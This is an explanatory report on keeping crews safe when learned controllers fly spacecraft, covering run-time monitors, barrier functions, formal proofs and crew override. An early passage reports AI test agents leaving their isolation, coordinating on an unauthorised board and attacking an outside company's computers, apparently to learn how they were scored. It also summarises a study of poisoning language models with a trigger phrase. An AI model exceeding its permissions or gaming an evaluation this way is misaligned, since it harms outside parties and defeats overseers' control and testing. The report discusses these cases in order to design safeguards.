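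Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 hostile documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The experiment tested a harmless effect on fairly small models, but it suggests that a larger training set doesn't dilute the poison. Developers who build on a general-purpose model can't inspect all its training data, so they need the external limits described earlier.

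### AI agents that exceeded their permissions

In 2026, AI agents also acted outside their authorised scope without any attacker. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a case at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, an outside company. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

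The OpenAI agents in the incident could run programs and were being tested on breaking into computers. A spacecraft assistant that can only search approved manuals and display text has no comparable way to act, so the incident is not evidence of how likely such an assistant is to cause harm. It is more relevant to proposals for agents that plan burns or manage power. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated and were not, so a spacecraft's developers should test whether their barriers contain the software that will fly. Written instructions to stay within limits are not such barriers. The incident is also a reason to test agents together, since several that behave well alone may not do so when they can exchange messages.

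### From benchmarks to an unforeseen emergency

A benchmark score predicts performance well when the real task resembles the benchmark. In these tests, fairly small changes made the scores unreliable predictors. The best of Nguyen's neural networks on one satellite was the worst on another, and the ranking of the docking teams changed when photographs replaced drawings. An unforeseen emergency would probably differ from the test cases more than these changes did.

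Low scores on recorded data are more informative than high ones, because a detector that misses 59% of the recorded faults is unlikely to do better with a fault unlike any of them, while a detector that catches them all might still miss a new one.

Learned systems may handle some surprises better than fixed software. A detector trained on normal operation doesn't need a rule for each fault, so it can notice one that no engineer imagined. A language model may supply facts about chemistry or medicine that are missing from the procedures. When the Apollo 13 crew needed to fit square canisters into round openings, engineers on Earth found the answer. For a similar problem at Mars, an assistant that could suggest three designs would be valuable even if two were useless, provided that the crew had time to try them safely.

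Developers could measure this ability directly by removing every example of one type of fault, such as cooling failures, from a system's training data and then testing it on only those faults. If the system normally catches 80% of faults but only 30% of a type missing from its training, the 30% is the better guide to how it would perform in an emergency. A separate team could also invent combinations of problems that the developers don't know about, such as a cooling failure while a sensor is stuck and one astronaut is ill. Language models are harder to test this way because their training data may already include accounts of most known spacecraft accidents, so a model that solves the Apollo 13 problem may be repeating the engineers' solution.

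## Run-time monitors and formal proof

Developers cannot test a learned controller in every situation it might meet, so they also look for ways to keep the crew safe when it makes a mistake. A run-time monitor checks the controller's commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. A formal proof shows mathematically that a system can never break a stated rule, as long as certain assumptions hold.

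*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controller. A monitor lets engineers use the controller sooner, because the crew's safety then depends mainly on the monitor and a backup controller, which are simpler and easier to verify.

### How a monitor works

Engineers call this design run-time assurance. It has four parts:

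- The primary controller does the work. It can be a neural network that nobody has fully verified.
- The monitor checks each command before it reaches the thrusters, valves or other equipment.
- The backup controller has a simpler job, such as stopping the craft, and engineers have verified that it can do it.
- The switching rule sets when the backup takes over and when the primary controller gets control back.

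Suppose a learned controller is steering a crew capsule towards a space station. The system might repeat this cycle once a second:

1. Sensors measure the capsule's distance and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a thrust.
3. The monitor calculates where the capsule would be, and how fast it would be moving, after one second of that thrust.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the capsule from there.
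5. If it could, the proposed command goes to the thrusters. If not, the backup's command goes instead.
6. The computer records what happened, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 matters because a collision can become unavoidable before contact. For example, a capsule 2 metres from the station, closing at 0.3 metres per second with weak brakes, cannot stop in time. The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a collision, as Auto GCAS does in the F-16.

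Spacecraft already carry fault detection software, which responds to failures that engineers predicted. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), distinguishes this from run-time assurance, which checks whether a controller's behaviour stays within set limits. A learned controller might steer a spacecraft into a station even when every component is working, and a run-time monitor can stop it without identifying the cause.

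### When the monitor must act

In a hypothetical approach, the capsule is closing at 0.3 metres per second, can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared, and does not yet have permission to touch the station. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 4.5 metres. If the system takes 2 seconds to detect a problem and start braking, the capsule travels another 0.6 metres, so the monitor must act before the distance falls to 5.1 metres.

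Sensor errors increase this limit. If the true speed could be higher than the reading by e_v, and the true distance shorter by e_d, the monitor must act at a measured distance of

$$d = \frac{(v+e_v)^2}{2a} + (v+e_v)\,t + e_d$$

where t is the delay. The table uses a speed error of 0.02 metres per second and a distance error of 0.5 metres. It also shows the effect of losing one of two equal braking thrusters, which halves a.

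| Condition | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Accurate sensors, both thrusters | 5.1 m |
| Sensor errors, both thrusters | 6.3 m |
| Accurate sensors, one thruster | 9.6 m |
| Sensor errors, one thruster | 11.4 m |

If a thruster has failed unnoticed and the monitor still uses the 5.1-metre limit, the capsule hits the station at about 0.21 metres per second. Designers could always assume that one thruster has failed, but then the capsule would have to slow to about 0.22 metres per second to keep that limit. Alternatively, the capsule could test its brakes briefly while still far away, and the monitor could use the larger limit if they are weak.

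### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

A switching monitor does not intervene until the last safe moment, when it gives the backup full control. Another kind intervenes earlier and more gently, making the smallest correction that keeps the command safe.

To calculate the correction, engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The control barrier condition says that the margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form it is

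$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease.

For the capsule, h can be the highest speed from which it could still stop, minus its actual speed, or h = √(2ad) − v. The condition then sets a minimum for the braking u:

$$u \ge \frac{av}{\sqrt{2ad}} - \alpha\left(\sqrt{2ad} - v\right)$$

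This example uses an α of 0.05 per second and ignores delay and sensor errors. If the capsule is closing at 0.3 metres per second and the learned controller commands coasting, the monitor allows this at 10 metres. At the same speed, it would require a quarter of full braking at 8 metres, nearly two-thirds at 6 metres and full braking at 4.5 metres. A switching monitor would allow coasting until 4.5 metres. When the learned controller already brakes enough, neither monitor changes its command.

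### Simulated docking and inspection

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of monitor on a simulated 12-kilogram craft approaching another from almost 10 kilometres away. Without a monitor, a deliberately aggressive conventional controller broke the speed limits. The main limit fell as the craft got closer, reaching 0.2 metres per second at the target.

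The researchers also compared two ways of finding the safe states. Engineers can work out a formula in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's path during flight. All four combinations kept the craft within its limits, but their computing times differed.

| Monitor | Relative computing time |
|---|---|
| Formula, switching | 1.0 |
| Formula, smallest correction | 3.3 |
| Simulated path, switching | 11.3 |
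| Simulated path, smallest correction | 13.3 |

The times are averages over 100 simulations, but all of them started from the same conditions, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it would fail. The monitor that combined simulated paths with switching also alternated rapidly between the two controllers. One remedy is a latched backup, which keeps control until a set condition is met. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using one if the ordinary monitor proves insufficient, or if a human operator wants to pause and investigate. Their backup steers the craft into an orbit around the target that it can follow without using fuel.

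*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) reports 2,000 simulated runs, with varied starting conditions, in which five craft flew around a sixth under a single monitor. The craft had to obey rules on collisions, speed and keeping sensors pointed away from the Sun. Each also had to be able to coast for 500 seconds without a collision if its thrusters failed. The craft broke no rule in any run. By the earlier formula for trials without a failure, the monitor's failure rate in similar simulations is probably below 0.15%.

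When each craft had its own monitor, 181 of the 2,000 runs failed, all involving the rule about pointing sensors at other craft. One craft's monitor did not account for conflicting rules that kept another craft from moving away as fast as expected. Two spacecraft with separate monitors near a station could have the same problem. The runs had no active primary controller, so they tested the monitors from many starting points but not against a learned controller's mistakes.

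Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ten for each combination of task, training method and monitor, and evaluated each one 100 times with and without a monitor. In the docking task, the craft had to come within 20 metres of its target at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The table gives results for docking in two dimensions with one training algorithm and a formula-based switching monitor.

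| How the controllers learned | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Average steps per attempt that broke a speed limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a monitor | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| Without a monitor, penalised for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| With a monitor | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| With a monitor, penalised for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

Without a monitor, the controllers in the third row docked 83% of the time but broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps, which the docking rate alone would not show. With the monitor on, the researchers counted its interventions instead of violations, so the table has no violation figures for those runs.

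Flying safely took longer. Turning the monitor on lengthened the third group's average attempt from 230 steps to 349. The last group's attempts averaged about 700 steps with or without the monitor, because these controllers had learned to fly slowly on their own. Even they failed to dock in over a tenth of attempts, and a crew short of oxygen might not survive a failure to dock, even a safe one.

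Some learned controllers came to depend on the monitor. In one set of tests with a monitor that simulated the backup's path, controllers trained without a penalty for triggering interventions docked 92% of the time with the monitor on and 34% with it off. If such a monitor failed, the crew would lose its protection and a competent controller at once. Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising interventions during training made dependence less likely. Developers should also test the learned controller with its monitor off.

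A monitor can also improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a controller for a simulated quadrotor that was meant to send fewer control updates. Removing the monitor from training and use shortened the average time between updates from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and the quadrotor kept less closely to its target state.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) moved these methods closer to flight in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*. They ran learned controllers and monitors on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, where most of the monitor designs took well under 2 milliseconds per command. They also flew drones that imitated the motion of satellites. The drones kept to their safety rules despite real disturbances, but they flew inside a cage with no crew involved.

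### What researchers have proved about neural networks

A proof could in principle make the monitor unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues report that their programme and researchers at Stanford proved that a network docking a craft in two dimensions would eventually bring it to its target from anywhere in a bounded region, and would never let it arrive too fast.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes part of the method, in which a program searches for any state from which the craft would still not be getting closer to its target after a certain number of steps, up to 20. The search looks several steps ahead because the craft sometimes moves away before it approaches. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into regions and allowed up to 30 hours of computing for each. If the program finds no such state, the craft must eventually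 move towards its target, but this alone does not prove that it will arrive or that it will do so gently.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) tested several network designs in 4,000 random simulated approaches each. Even small networks learned to dock, but no network of any size was reliably safe. The paper then used a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number falls at each step until the craft docks, and is higher in every unsafe state than at any permitted starting point, the craft must dock safely. A program searches for exceptions, and the researchers retrain until it finds none. They chose the smallest networks for which this process would finish in a reasonable time.

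A proof may also cover only a narrow set of starting conditions. The docking problem in *POLAR-Express* (2023) is to prove that a craft stays below a speed limit for 120 control steps. The craft starts inside a square 2 metres wide at one exact velocity, so the proof does not cover a craft that starts slightly faster.

Another option is to give the network a smaller role. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) examines a design in which a conventional controller does the docking and a network adds a correction. It analyses how strongly disturbances in thrust would affect the craft's motion.

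These methods become much harder to use as the problem grows. Describing a capsule's motion in two-dimensional docking takes four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 10,000 regions to check. A real capsule also moves in a third dimension and rotates, so describing its motion takes 12 numbers, which gives a trillion regions. Docking networks are also tiny by current standards. The networks Hamilton and colleagues trained for two-dimensional docking had about 4,600 learned numbers, while the smallest version of Llama 3.1, the model family behind NASA's medical assistant, has 8 billion.

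Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving that the monitor works. Dunlap and colleagues proved by hand that their craft's thrusters could keep it below the speed limit even in the worst state they considered. That proof holds whatever the primary controller commands, so it applies to a network of any size.

### Limits of the guarantee

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. The docking models treat both craft as single points and assume that the target follows a circular orbit. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so engineers must state exactly what it does and does not guarantee. If dust clogs a thruster or the crew load extra cargo, the capsule may not brake as the model predicts.

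Engineers can allow for some of this in the proof. *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) presents a controller that keeps a craft safe under any disturbance up to a stated size. The drawback is that the craft must always leave room for the worst disturbance. In the capsule example, a constant push of 0.002 metres per second squared towards the station would raise the 5.1-metre limit to about 6.4 metres.

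Physical tests can reveal errors in the model. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 formal requirements. Run-time monitors detected faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that requirements could seem to hold in simulation but conflict with the limits of real hardware.

The property a monitor must check may be harder to state than the model. A monitor can calculate whether a capsule is about to hit a station, but no sensor measures whether a diagnosis is right. For a medical assistant, ordinary software could block a drug on the patient's allergy list or a dose above the daily maximum. But advice to wait and see would pass both checks even if the patient had appendicitis. The practical solution is to use monitors for the rules engineers can define and leave the rest of the decision to a person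 with independent evidence, such as a second test.

A hovering lander and the habitat's carbon dioxide removal system cannot safely stop for long, so they need a fail-functional design, one that keeps doing the essential job after a failure. The backup for the habitat's learned air controller could be a fixed program that keeps the fan running and switches between the sorbent beds on a timer.

A lander's monitor must also switch to the backup while enough propellant remains to land. If the lander can hover for 60 seconds and the backup needs 40 seconds to land, the monitor has to switch within the first 20. In the inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues used a similar rule for fuel, with a backup that steered the craft into an orbit that needed no fuel. In that orbit, the craft could still break other safety rules, such as keeping a sensor pointed away from the Sun. A backup may therefore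 be safe in only one phase of a flight, and a lander would probably need several backups.

Finally, a monitor can fail if its sensors are wrong. Suppose the capsule's distance sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres, and both the learned controller and the monitor use it. The monitor would start the backup at a true distance of 2.1 metres, and the capsule would hit the station at about 0.24 metres per second. To guard against this common-cause failure, engineers can give the monitor a second sensor of a different type and have it use the shorter of the two distances. But either sensor could then stop a good approach by reading too short.

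### The monitor and the crew's override

A monitor can leave authority with the crew. Astronauts can override the learned controller while the monitor keeps checking commands, including their own. Hobbs and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which people steered a model spacecraft with a joystick and the monitor kept its sensor from pointing in a forbidden direction. On a capsule, a monitor could keep an accidental push on the stick from causing a collision.

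But the monitor can also be wrong. If its sensor reads 3 metres when the station is 30 metres away, it will block the capsule's approach, even when the crew urgently need to dock. NASA's override clause would generally require a way for the crew to override the monitor, unless taking over would itself be catastrophic. Designers could let the crew bypass the monitor with a separate, deliberate action. They could also show the crew the reason for each intervention and an independent distance reading.

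The crew also need time to decide. If the monitor acts at 5.1 metres and the capsule is closing at 0.3 metres per second, a warning at 8.1 metres gives them 10 seconds. That may be enough to take over from the learned controller, but probably not to work out which of two sensors is wrong. If the sensors disagree, it would be safer for the crew to let the monitor stop the capsule and investigate afterwards.

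Changing the monitor's settings is another form of override. In the prototype that Hobbs and colleagues built, human operators can change safety limits, rank them or switch them off during flight. This helps if conditions change, but typing 0.51 instead of 5.1 metres would remove most of the protection. A crewed version could lock the limits that prevent collisions and require two people to change them. The researchers have integrated the prototype with their drone laboratory and planned a later study of how well experienced spacecraft operators can use it.
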